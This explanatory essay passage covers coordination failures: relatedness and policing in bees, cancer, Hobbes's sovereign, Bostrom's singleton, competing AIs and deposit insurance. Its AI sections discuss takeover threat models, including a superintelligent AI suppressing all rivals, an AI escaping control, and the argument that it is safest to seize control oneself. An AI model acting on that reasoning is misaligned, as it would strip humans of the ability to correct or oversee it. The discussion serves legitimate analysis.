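The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources, which is greater than 1 for anyone more selfish than average. The second is the amount to share, which shrinks as average selfishness rises. In a large group where everyone's selfishness is 0.5, each member gets 0.5. A lone member at 0.6 gets 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so selfishness spreads. Among unrelated members, it keeps spreading until z̄ reaches 1 and there is nothing left to share.

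Relatives behave differently because they tend to carry the same genes. Their *relatedness*, r, is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings in most animals and 0 for strangers. If a gene makes one member more selfish by a small amount d, it makes the group more selfish by rd on average. The member's share then grows by a proportion (1 − r)d/z, while the total shrinks by a proportion rd/(1 − z). Selfishness stops changing when these are equal, which happens at z = 1 − r. The group's output is then 1 − z = r, so clones lose nothing to competition, full siblings lose half their possible output, and strangers lose all of it. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (2011) describes this result as efficiency improving in proportion to relatedness.

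Rose and Bill's game has the same structure. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* starts from Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. In the giving game, r must be above 1/3, the same as the weight Rose had to place on Bill's payoff. Selection can therefore favour helping between relatives even in animals that feel no concern for each other.

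### Policing

Most groups are not clones. To model them, Frank's *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) adds a second trait, policing, in which individuals spend some of their own resources on repressing competition within the group. If policing at level p stops a fraction p of that competition, selfishness settles at (1 − r)/(1 − p(1 − r)). This is higher than without policing, because striving for a larger share does less damage to the group. The table gives the figures for siblings, leaving out the cost of policing.

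| Siblings, r = 1/2 | Selfishness | Group output |
|---|---|---|
| No policing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policing stops 80% of competition | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The same siblings, if policing suddenly ends | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The last row is worse than the first. Frank compares it to a fish that explodes when brought to the surface because the outside pressure no longer balances the pressure inside it. A policed group can be more productive than an unpoliced one, but also more dangerous to its members if the policing fails.

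Taylor's objection to sanctions applies here too, because an individual that polices loses fitness while the whole group benefits. Relatedness (r) partly answers the objection. If full policing takes a fraction c of an individual's fitness, selection in this version of the model favors a little policing whenever c is less than 1 − r and r is above zero. For example, a group with r = 1/4 and c = 0.1 has an output of 0.25 without policing, but selection drives policing to its maximum and raises output to 0.9, after subtracting the fitness lost to policing. Selection doesn't favor policing at either extreme of relatedness, since complete strangers gain nothing by it and clones have no competition to suppress. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that among vespid wasps, the family that includes yellowjackets and hornets, policing is most intense in the least related groups.

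Honeybees show why an individual might police others for its own benefit. Worker bees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to a son of the queen. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. It is 3/8 for one male, but about 0.15 for a dozen, which is typical of honeybees. Each worker would therefore do best by laying her own eggs and destroying those of other workers. She needs no reward for this, because every egg she eats makes room for a brother who is more closely related to her.

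Workers do eat one another's eggs. The biologist Kirk Visscher found in 1989 that in honeybee colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand was the son of a worker. Most workers don't try to lay. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine species of wasp with the honeybee in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid in species where policing removed more of their eggs. In Frank's model of the exploding fish, which seems to show the opposite, striving uses up none of the individual's resources. Laying eggs takes food and time, so when others will eat nearly all of them, a worker does better by helping to raise the queen's. Like the fine on keeping, which nobody ends up paying, the threat works by deterrence.

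If the queen dies and the colony cannot replace her, policing breaks down and many workers start laying eggs. They raise a last generation of males while the colony dwindles. The workers always had the ability and the motive to compete, and losing the queen was enough to bring the competition back.

### How a body keeps its cells in line

A human body begins as one fertilised egg, and almost all its cells carry the same genes, so in Frank's model r is close to 1 and selfishness close to 0. A body formed from a mixture of many parents' cells would start with conflicts inside it. The single-cell start also stops most cheats from accumulating over generations. A fast-dividing lineage may spread through the liver, but it dies with the body. If an egg or sperm carries the mutation that causes fast division, every cell of the child inherits it. The mutant cells then have no normal cells to exploit,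 and a badly disordered child does not survive to pass the mutation on.

Genes can also compete within a body. Each parent has two copies of most genes and puts one into each egg or sperm through a kind of cell division called *meiosis*. When meiosis is fair, each copy has a 50% chance of being included, and a gene can become more common only by making the body more successful or by luck. The paper on evolutionary policing theory lists this kind of randomised reproduction, along with policing and punishment, as ways to unite the interests of a group's members.

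Some genes break the rule. Wild house mice can carry a set of linked genes called the t haplotype, which males pass on to 90% or more of their young. A gene that males passed on at this rate and females at the usual 50% would spread by about 40% a generation while it was rare, even if it didn't benefit the mice. By comparison, the island's foragers gained about 1% a generation on the artists. The t haplotype has not taken over because many mice that inherit two copies die or are infertile. Similar conflicts arise among plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* examines how plasmids can evolve both to restrain one another's copying and to respond to that restraint, and finds some form of restraint at every level from genes to insect colonies.

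Cancer occurs when restraint fails among a body's own cells. Cells make errors when they copy their DNA, and their daughter cells inherit those errors, so lineages come to differ. The lineages compete for space and blood, and those that divide faster crowd out the others. All four conditions from the island are present again, and thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion. Damaged cells usually stop dividing or destroy themselves, so the immune system does not deserve the sole credit Alexander gives it for preventing cancer. These defences are good but imperfect, and the World Health Organization attributes nearly one death in six to cancer. Most of those deaths come late in life, when people have already had their children and selection among people has little effect.

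Nintil objects to cancer as an example because cells don't understand incentives, and one that did would not turn cancerous, since it would die with the body. No cell decides to defect, but selection favors cells that leave more descendants in the meantime, even if they all die with the body in the end. Occasionally the lineage survives. One cancer of dogs spreads between animals during mating and has outlived its first host by thousands of years.

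### Do the parties still exist?

A muscle cell never had ends of its own, so it is hard to say that the body took any agency from it. A worker bee is a better test because she chooses which flowers to visit and keeps working ovaries and a reproductive interest that differs from the queen's. She can lay an egg, though she will probably lose it to policing. She can't realistically leave, because a lone worker cannot found a colony. Like a fine, policing mostly affects what she gains from her choices and leaves the conflict of interest in place.

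*The evolution of competition and policing* also describes a more complete change, in which a community of individuals merges into a single functional unit. A healthy body comes close to this and resembles one of Radner's teams. Such a merger ends the failure by eliminating the separate parties to it. If Rose and Bill became one person who owned both caps, nobody would need to persuade them to trade. Cells lose nothing by merging because they are not subjects who could lose anything, but people who already have ends of their own would no longer exist as separate agents.

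Merging also leaves the resulting larger units free to compete with one another. Assadi notes that the largest organised units have grown over the history of life, from single cells to animals to societies, but no organism since the beginning has included all of life. Bees that cooperate inside their own hive will rob a weaker hive of its honey. Each rat on Alexander's island consists of billions of cells that work together almost perfectly, and this cooperation makes the rat better at taking food from the other rats.

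## A single authority over everything

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why people cannot live together without a ruler, as bees and ants do. He thought that the private good of these creatures is the same as their common good, so each helps the rest by following its own appetites. This is not entirely true of bees, whose workers eat one another's eggs. People, he argued, compete for honour, and many believe they could govern better than their rulers. They also live together by agreement, not by nature, and because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", they need a ruler to enforce what they agree.

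Hobbes rejects several remedies less drastic than a single permanent authority. A small alliance gives no security, because an enemy needs only a few more men to overpower it. A large crowd is no better if its members follow their own judgment, since they will disagree about how to use their strength and get in one another's way, as Upper and Lower did at the sluices. A union under one command for a single war doesn't last, because the victors' interests soon diverge and they fight among themselves. Hobbes concludes that people must permanently give all their power to one man or one assembly. Each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do too, and fear of the sovereign then keeps them to their agreements.

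Hobbes asks subjects to submit their wills and judgments in matters that concern the common peace and safety, which leaves them free to choose a trade or a spouse. But the sovereign decides which matters concern peace and safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Hobbes holds that subjects should not dispute the sovereign's power and should never rebel. They keep their own ends and most of their choices, but lose nearly all ability to refuse the sovereign's commands.

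The agreement that creates the sovereign seems to be another promise that nobody can enforce. Hobbes says a sovereign can also gain power by conquest, which doesn't depend on a prior promise. But obeying a ruler also differs from Rose and Bill's choice of whether to give. Someone who expects everyone else to obey the king will face all of them if he disobeys alone, so he does best to obey, whatever he thinks of the king. This mechanism can support a terrible king as well as a good one, and it kept the citizens of Alexander's imaginary country giving themselves electric shocks.

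A sovereign ends the fighting only among his own subjects. Hobbes saw that kingdoms treat one another as small families once did, and expand whenever they can claim to be in danger.

### From a walled garden to a Gardener

Alexander's argument for a universal authority starts from a similar premise. Escaping a trap takes an agreement and a way to enforce it, which governments, guilds, religions and groups of friends can all supply. But the members of these institutions also compete, so the institutions fall into traps of their own. The United States tries to deal with this through checks and balances, and Saudi Arabia by putting one man in charge. Alexander calls a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", who has won every competition and so does not have to sacrifice anything to win the next one. The drawback is that everyone then depends on one man's whims, and he could be a tyrant like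 Caligula.

Even a well-run country has neighbours, whose armies, ideas and cheap goods can get past its walls. It can lose to them, join the race to the bottom or spend more and more on defence. Suppose defence takes 5% of its income, and its neighbours' economies grow 1% a year faster than its own. If the share of income needed for defence rises in proportion to the neighbours' relative strength, it doubles about every 70 years and reaches 100% after about 300. But if better technology also makes defence 1% cheaper each year, the share stays at about 5%. Alexander's claim that no wall is high enough is therefore a prediction about technology, and it would be wrong if defenders gained the kind of advantage Assadi describes.

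Alexander doesn't expect any weaker protection to last. He thinks four things currently stop traps from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that competitors often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, for example, must treat its workers well enough to keep them. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the workers lose that protection. Technology can also wear away spare resources and physical limits. Coordination works only while the people coordinating have more than half the force.

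Alexander concludes that only his universal Gardener could preserve human values. He thinks a superintelligent AI could fill this role, because machines that design better machines might improve so fast that one of them would get far enough ahead of every rival to suppress competition permanently. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, counts Alexander's essay among the most influential writings of this century for AI researchers.

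### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

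Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than monarchs. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count those cultures and their values together as one agency. He also includes a world in which everyone follows a single moral code that tells them to favour other followers, provided the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society.

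The giving game shows how such a code could be self-enforcing. Suppose players meet at random, and followers of the code check each round whether their partner follows it too, which lowers their payoff by 0.5. They give to other followers and keep when matched with anyone else. If a fraction f of the players follow the code, a follower gets 3f + (1 − f) − 0.5 = 0.5 + 2f on average, while everyone else gets 1. Followers therefore do better than non-followers when f is above 1/4. Below that, the code dies out, so a world without it is also stable.

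The code runs into trouble when most players follow it. Someone who gives to everyone without checking saves 0.5 and loses 1 only when he meets an outsider, so once more than half the players are followers, he does better than those who check. The code would therefore have to require checking, and followers would have to verify that others had checked. This would be much easier for agents that could inspect one another's intentions with little effort.

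According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. This makes the claim that only a singleton can end multipolar traps partly true by definition. If a thousand independent states found a reliable way to settle every global problem as it arose, and nobody could overturn it, together they would form a singleton. The claim still excludes a world that has solved its problems so far but has no general ability to solve the next one.

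But a singleton does not require central control. Bostrom writes that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might guarantee only security and a few other background conditions, and people might hardly notice it. Alexander's garden is a much narrower idea, because one gardener dictates where everything goes.

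Singletons could also differ in how they end failures. A world republic could remove bad equilibria through its courts, while the moral code only holds them off. Shared values would remove many conflicts, but not failures like the one in the game of A and B. An authority that controlled which technologies and kinds of agent came into existence would come closest to removing the source of such failures. Bostrom hopes that a good singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. It could also steer evolution by changing which agents leave the most descendants. That would stop even Carlsmith's locusts, though the singleton would have to override them to do it.

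### Does a ruler stand outside competition?

A king who needs supporters must still compete to keep them. Suppose he collects 100 in taxes and can stay in power only with the support of ten generals. He spends 60 on canals, which are worth 1 to each of the kingdom's thousand inhabitants, and divides the other 40 among the generals. Each general gets 4 in pay and 1 from the canals. A rival offers to abandon the canals, pay the generals 8 each and keep 20 for himself. Unless the generals doubt this promise, the king must abandon the canals too, even though they cost 60 and are worth 1,000 to the kingdom.

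This is one of Alexander's traps, with the throne as the prize. If a politician needs 500 votes, a rival who shared all the taxes among those voters could give them only 0.2 each, less than the canals are worth to them. An absolute ruler may therefore be under more pressure than an elected one to sacrifice the public, because he has fewer people to satisfy.

Kings also die, and Hobbes wants the reigning sovereign to choose the heir so that war doesn't return at each death. But possible heirs and their backers have reason to compete long before the king dies. A sovereign assembly can outlive its members, but they may form factions.

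A machine might avoid some of these problems. It would not age, and if it ran its own factories and weapons it would not need generals. But Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes that a single agent could keep its aims coherent even within a limited sphere, let alone define the entire future.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, is more optimistic about this. Large human organisations eventually lose the benefits of size because their members pursue their own ends and communicate slowly, at around one word a second. The parts of an AI might exchange the internal states of their networks at terabytes a second, and he hopes they would have no conflicting aims. This is speculative, and copies of an AI that kept learning in different places might diverge, as the cells in a body do.

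### Who restrains the enforcer?

A ruler whom nobody can challenge may still misuse his power. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasts two ancient views of this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it was useless for men to set guards over wives they distrusted, because nobody could trust the guards either. Plato thought that a city's guardians should be trustworthy, and that it was absurd to suppose they needed oversight.

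Hobbes argued for absolute power. If the law limited the sovereign, he reasoned, somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had broken it and be able to punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign, and would either have no limits or need another judge in turn. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* replies that a complex system like that of the United States may escape this regress if it follows determinate rules. A president, a legislature and a court can then each have final authority over some matters without any of them having it over everything.

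The severity of the regress depends on what tempts the enforcers. In the earlier example, it cost Bill 0.5 to fine Rose 1.5, a third of the fine. If his only temptation is to save the 0.5, a second guard can threaten him with a slightly larger fine, which would cost her about 0.17 to impose. A third guard could make her impose it at a cost of about 0.06, and a fourth could make the third act at a cost of about 0.02. Even a very weak sense of duty would then be enough to make the fourth guard act.

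Bribery has the opposite effect. Rose would pay up to 1.5 to avoid the fine, so Bill could gain as much as 2 by taking her money and saving the 0.5 it would cost him to fine her. A second guard must therefore threaten Bill with a fine of at least 2. Imposing it would cost the second guard 0.67, and Bill would pay up to 2 to avoid it, so she could gain as much as 2.67 by letting him off. The possible gain from taking a bribe grows by a third with each new guard, so adding guards makes the problem worse.

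One possible solution is to end the chain with someone who cannot be corrupted. In MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007), Hurwicz's son Maxim gives a simplified account of the theory, in which "interveners" act altruistically. This is close to Plato's view. Alexander also needs such a figure, because his Gardener has to share human values without anyone forcing it to.

Another way out is for the enforcers to restrain one another. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture honouring Hurwicz, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory of how people enforce institutions within larger games. For example, a judge may uphold the constitution because she expects voters, police and other judges to turn against her if she doesn't, and they may expect the same of each other. Myerson suggests analysing enforcement with *curb sets*, which are sets of choices such that anyone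 who expects the others to stay within the set does best to stay within it too. A game may have several such sets, and people can settle on one because it is a *focal point*, meaning that it stands out and each expects the others to choose it.

An arrangement of this kind doesn't require anyone to be incorruptible. But other sets of expectations are still possible, so people may abandon the constitution if enough of them expect the rest to. While they keep to it, they hold off tyranny or civil war, but either could still happen.

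Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any internal challenge. The traps might then never return. But mind control would take away people's own goals, which even Hobbes let subjects keep, and nobody could correct the singleton if its aims were wrong.

### What competition between states protects

Bostrom concedes that a singleton would make all of civilisation depend on one authority. When a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology can reach it from abroad, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because there would be no other society.

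Suppose each government has a 1% chance of turning bad in any decade. In a world of many states, pressure and example from other states might give each bad government a 20% chance of recovering per decade. In the long run, about 5% of governments would be bad at any time. A single authority with the same chance of turning bad, and no chance of recovery, would have a 63% chance of turning bad within a thousand years. But if competition between states carried a 1% chance per decade of a war that killed everyone, the world of many states would also have a 63% chance of ending within that time. The comparison depends on these probabilities, which nobody knows.

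Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself to reduce the risk. People could then compare ways of life and perhaps move between them, but only as long as the singleton allowed it. He also warns that some singletons would add costly layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous while its opponents had significant power.

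### Control and letting go

Alexander calls the trade-off between tyranny and a lack of coordination a really hard problem, but by the end of his essay he chooses the Gardener. Carlsmith says Alexander seems willing to "risk Stalin, at least substantially". He sees a similar tendency in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he doesn't actually advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

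The argument for such proposals is that nature is indifferent, competition rewards power rather than goodness, and other agents want different things, so it is safest to take control oneself. An AI that wanted only paperclips could reason the same way. In an October 2024 lecture, Carlsmith adds that the argument could also apply between people. If small differences in values matter enough, even your mother or best friend, given unlimited power, might create a universe that was worthless to you.

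Carlsmith would rather start from how people with different values already live together. If your neighbour has a pointless hobby, you don't take over his backyard to put it to better use, but you don't let him torture people there. Carlsmith recommends caring about what others value, tolerating differences, and respecting property and other boundaries. He values these norms partly for their own sake and partly because they help agents with different aims cooperate.

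These norms cannot fully replace enforcement, since an agent who respects boundaries may lose to one who doesn't. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and that if the reasons for such a law also apply to AI, people should act on them. In the lecture he also warns against overcorrecting, and recalls Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to be gentle with grizzly bears until one ate him. A danger can be real even if people could use it to justify frightening actions.

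### One dominant AI or many

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer Ramez Naam contrasts two ideas of safety. In one, trustworthy people build a single extremely powerful AI and design it well. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs that keep one another in check. The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* says that most plausible scenarios in which human-level AI arrives soon tend to concentrate power in one place, either because governments get involved or because one AI escapes control, and suggests considering decentralised alternatives.

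Millidge argues that *alignment*, the effort to give AI systems aims that are good for people, has to work the first time if one AI dominates, whereas with many AIs people can learn from the failures of early systems. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, but that trial and error with earlier systems later produced methods that worked reasonably well. A few badly aligned AIs need not be disastrous if attack is no easier than defence and most of the others are well aligned. The danger of having many AIs is that selection would favour those that spent the least effort on people.

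Whether one AI could take over depends partly on how its lead compares with the time it needs to double its abilities. An AI three months ahead of its closest rival is eight times as capable if it doubles its abilities every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes six months. Millidge notes that training a successor now commonly takes three to six months, and he suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns. But he admits that an AI might learn to improve itself without retraining, which could be much faster.

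Rivals could also combine against the leader. Suppose one AI has a strength of 1.5 and three others each have a strength of 1. The strongest can defeat any one of the others but not two together, and they have reason to act before it gets further ahead. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which human players form coalitions against whoever is winning. He expects a few powerful AIs to end up in a fairly stable balance, though he thinks it would be foolhardy to predict this with confidence. He points out that measures that stop a misaligned AI from taking over could also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals.

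In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international organisations. Millidge's forecast does not directly contradict this, because it is for the medium term.

A balance between AIs could still be a coordination failure if they used most of their resources to guard against one another. In the games Millidge describes, the players usually end up in two evenly matched coalitions that fight for the rest of the game. He suggests that AIs might instead agree to share the universe in proportion to the power each had on Earth. If they could make the agreement binding and prevent anyone from overturning it, they might together satisfy Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even though no single AI had defeated the others.

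## Bank runs and deposit insurance

Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace by threatening to punish people, while a government that insures bank deposits promises to repay depositors if their bank fails. If depositors believe the promise, the government may never have to pay. They can still withdraw their money whenever they like, even though mass withdrawals ruin banks.

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) explains how a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. In a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog, Dybvig recalls that when they first presented the paper, someone in the audience asked why anybody should care, since there weren't any bank runs anymore. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the model, says the article almost certainly contributed to the rise in the number of countries with national deposit insurance,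 from 20 to 87 in the two decades after it was published.

### One bank, two outcomes

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) illustrates the model with a hundred depositors, and this version simplifies the figures slightly. Each person deposits 1. The bank invests the money in projects that pay 2 per unit if it holds them for two years, but only 1 if it sells them after one. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money after one year. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and when the year is up, each depositor learns only whether she is one of them. The bank promises 1.2 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

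If only the 25 withdraw, the bank sells 30 units of its projects to pay them. The other 70 grow to 140, so each of the 75 who waited gets about 1.87. People who owned the projects directly would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they didn't. The bank in effect insures them against a sudden need for cash. It pays slightly less on average, 1.70 instead of 1.75, but most people would accept this in return for getting more if they need the money early.

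If all hundred try to withdraw, the bank sells everything for 100, pays 83 people 1.2 each, and has almost nothing left for the other 17. A depositor who expects this will get nothing if she waits, because the other 99 will empty the bank. If she joins the queue, she has about a five in six chance of getting 1.2. Running is therefore her best response when the others run, so everybody running is a Nash equilibrium. The depositors get only 1 each on average, and the projects that would have doubled in value end early.

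Both outcomes are stable, as in the game of A and B, so a run is a coordination failure in the narrow sense. Depositors become rivals only once the run begins, when each payment to someone at the front of the queue leaves less for the people behind.

A few nervous people are not enough to start a run. Someone who doesn't need her money early does better to wait as long as she expects no more than 66 others to withdraw. Each person who waits gets about 1.22 if 66 people withdraw, but about 1.19 if 67 do, which is less than the 1.2 from withdrawing early. Because expectations have to shift so far, Diamond argues that a run needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and knows that others have seen. Even a false newspaper story could be enough, because readers who know it is false may still expect others to act on it. He suggests that a bank would be wise to have a large lobby so that a queue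 doesn't reach the street.

The bank could prevent runs by promising early withdrawers only 1. But its customers would then get exactly what they would have got by owning the projects themselves, so the bank would be no use to them.

### Closing the counter

Before deposit insurance, banks often stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. Suppose the bank announces that it will close the counter after 66 people have withdrawn. Anyone who waits will get at least 1.22, so patient depositors have no reason to run. If they all understand this, only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw and the counter stays open.

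This works well as long as the bank can estimate accurately how many people will need their money. If an epidemic leaves 80 depositors in need instead of 25, the counter closes before 14 of them can withdraw. The bank also has to convince people that it will close the counter in time. Diamond and Dybvig cite the economic historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who found that Americans who lived through suspensions considered them far from satisfactory. Suspension prevents the run by limiting depositors' freedom to withdraw, so it does the most harm when many of them need their money.

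### A promise that nobody has to keep

Now suppose a guarantor promises at least 1.3 to anyone who waits, and pays whatever part of that the bank cannot. Anyone the bank turns away counts as waiting.

| Number who withdraw early | Each person who waits gets, without the guarantee | With the guarantee | Guarantor pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 70 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 7 |
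| 80 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 18 |
| 83 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 21.3 |

An early withdrawal never pays more than 1.2, so each depositor who can wait knows she does better by waiting, whatever the others do. Only the 25 who cannot wait withdraw, the others get 1.87, and the guarantor pays nothing. The guarantee therefore removes the run as an equilibrium rather than merely holding it off. Unlike the fine on Rose and Bill, it does not penalise depositors who run anyway.

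The guarantor also doesn't need to know who needs the money. An official who tried to prevent the run by ordering 75 people to wait would have to find out which 75 could wait, and depositors who wanted cash would have an incentive to claim an emergency. With the guarantee in place, people who can wait choose to do so. Central control would take that choice away from depositors, who know better than anyone else whether they need the money.

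In this example, the guarantee prevents failures caused by fear and costs nothing, because the projects are certain to pay 2 and exactly 25 people need their money early. But the guarantor would have to cover losses from bad investments. If the projects unexpectedly paid only 1 after two years, the 75 people who waited would share 70, and the guarantor would owe them another 27.5.

### Why the guarantor needs the power to tax

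The promise prevents a run only if people believe it. Suppose a private insurer backs it with a reserve of 10. If 83 people withdraw, the remaining 17 share that 10 and the 0.8 that the bank has left, or about 0.64 each. That is less than the 1.2 paid to each person who withdraws, so a depositor who expects a run should join it, and the run is an equilibrium again. The insurer could hold 22 instead, but it would have to keep that money in cash in case of a run rather than invest it in projects that would double its value. An insurer that covered many banks could hold a smaller reserve if runs happened at one bank at a time, but a panic can cause runs on all of them at once.

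A government can promise more than it has in reserve because it can raise money afterwards, even from people who never agreed to pay. Diamond and Dybvig show how a tax could work in their version of the guarantee, which promises everyone the full amount the bank owes them. If all hundred depositors withdrew 1.2 each, the bank would owe 120 but could raise only 100. A tax of 0.2 on each depositor would cover the gap and leave each with 1. The bank can't do this itself because it pays people in order of arrival and can't take the money back. Depositors who can foresee the tax have no reason to run, so the government doesn't need to collect it. Creating money to pay the claims would also be a tax, since it would reduce the value of the money people already hold.

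The power to tax is coercive, and taxpayers can't opt out of the guarantee. But the government does not use this power to direct depositors, who still choose whether to have an account, which bank to use and when to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig compare deposit insurance to contract enforcement, which also lets people make their own arrangements.

### Failures before and after 1934

Roughly 9,000 American banks failed or suspended business between 1930 and 1933, about 4,000 of them in 1933. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) that year, and its insurance took effect on 1 January 1934. Nine insured banks failed in 1934.

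Insurance explains only part of this drop. Many of the weakest banks had already gone out of business, the government had closed every bank in March 1933 and reopened only those it considered sound, and the economy was recovering. But failures stayed rare for decades. When they became common again, in the 1980s and after 2008, no one lost insured deposits. According to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), the agency has fully protected every insured deposit since it began.

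Banks can still fail without a run. On 27 November 2026, regulators closed United Fidelity, an Indiana bank, because they judged it unlikely to meet its obligations. Kiplinger's *First Citizens Bank Takes Over United Fidelity* reports that First Citizens took over the bank and opened its branches the following Monday.

The insurance has always had a limit. It was $2,500 per depositor at the start of 1934 and $5,000 by July, which fully covered 98% of depositors. Congress raised it six more times, reaching $100,000 in 1980 and $250,000 in 2008, partly to keep up with inflation. By the end of 2022, more than 99% of accounts were below the limit. But the few larger accounts held so much money that uninsured deposits reached 46.6% of total deposits in 2021, their highest share since 1949.

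### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and 94% of its domestic deposits were uninsured. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its unrealized losses slightly exceeded its core capital. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise money by issuing shares. Investors posted warnings on social media. By the end of the next day, depositors had withdrawn $42 billion, more than a fifth of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank the following morning.

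The run spread to Signature Bank in New York, where almost 90% of deposits were uninsured. It lost a fifth of its deposits within hours on 10 March, and regulators closed it two days later. The government then used an emergency exception in the law to protect all depositors at both banks, including those with deposits above the insured limit.

These runs partly fit the model, since each large depositor had to worry about how fast the others would leave. But the depositors also had real grounds for concern. Silicon Valley Bank would have received the face value of its bonds if it had kept them to maturity, but it had to sell at a loss to pay depositors who left early. Full insurance would probably have stopped the withdrawals, though it would not have repaired the bank's finances.

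A rescue after the event is also less reliable than a promise made beforehand. Diamond and Dybvig point out that when officials can choose whether to help, depositors may run because they doubt that help will come. In the week that ended on 15 March 2023, deposits rose by $120 billion at the 25 largest American banks and fell by $185 billion at smaller ones. Depositors were free to leave, and many seem to have expected the government to rescue the largest banks. *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill* (Mueller, March 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Bill Hagerty complained that this expectation gave big banks an unfair advantage.

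The bill that Mueller describes would let the FDIC set a limit of up to $5 million for some accounts that pay no interest, which businesses often use for payroll. An earlier version proposed $10 million. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026), House Republicans introduced three related bills the same day, including one that would set up emergency guarantees for such accounts. The general limit was still $250,000 in November 2026.

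Depositors can already insure more than the limit by dividing their money among several banks, and some banks do this for them by exchanging parts of large deposits. In September 2026 the FDIC gave banks more room for these exchanges (PYMNTS, *FDIC Deposit Rule Gives Banks More Room for Business Cash*, 2026). A group of community banks also plans to offer private insurance above the limit, although Wack notes that earlier private schemes have a mixed record (*Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, 2026).

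The same kind of failure can occur outside banks. Diamond and Dybvig give the example of a firm that pays for long-term projects with very short-term bonds. If each lender expects the others to stop lending, each has a reason to stop too, and a sound firm can fail. Deposit insurance removes the bad equilibrium for the deposits it covers, but people can still create the same problem with other kinds of debt.

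### Who pays for the guarantee?

The main objection to deposit insurance is that it creates *moral hazard*, an incentive for banks to take more risk because someone else will bear the losses. Diamond and Dybvig assumed that the bank's projects were riskless, so their model leaves this out, but they expected that insurance for real banks would have to come with regulation.

Suppose a bank has 5 from its owners and 95 from depositors, and owes the depositors 95 a year later. Safe loans would turn the 100 into 104 and leave the owners with 9. Risky loans would turn it into 120 or 80, with equal probability. If the deposits are insured, the owners get 25 when the risky loans succeed and nothing when they fail, an average of 12.5. They therefore prefer the risky loans, even though these return only 100 on average and cost the insurer an average of 7.5. Uninsured depositors who understood the risk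 would demand 110 when the loans succeeded, to make up for getting only 80 when they failed. The owners would then average only 5 from the risky loans and would choose the safe ones.

An insurer can restore the bank's incentive to be careful in several ways. It could charge the bank 7.5 for making the risky loans, if it could tell which loans were risky. It could also require the owners to put in more of the money. With 20 from the owners and 80 from depositors, safe loans would leave the owners with 24 and risky ones with an average of 20. Supervisors can also forbid some risks. Each measure leaves depositors free but limits what banks can do or makes it more expensive. Banks also pay for the insurance fund. *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* (Hill, 2026) reports a proposal to cut their annual payments by $4 billion, or roughly a third, which implies that they currently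 pay about $12 billion. They may pass some of the cost on to depositors through lower interest rates.

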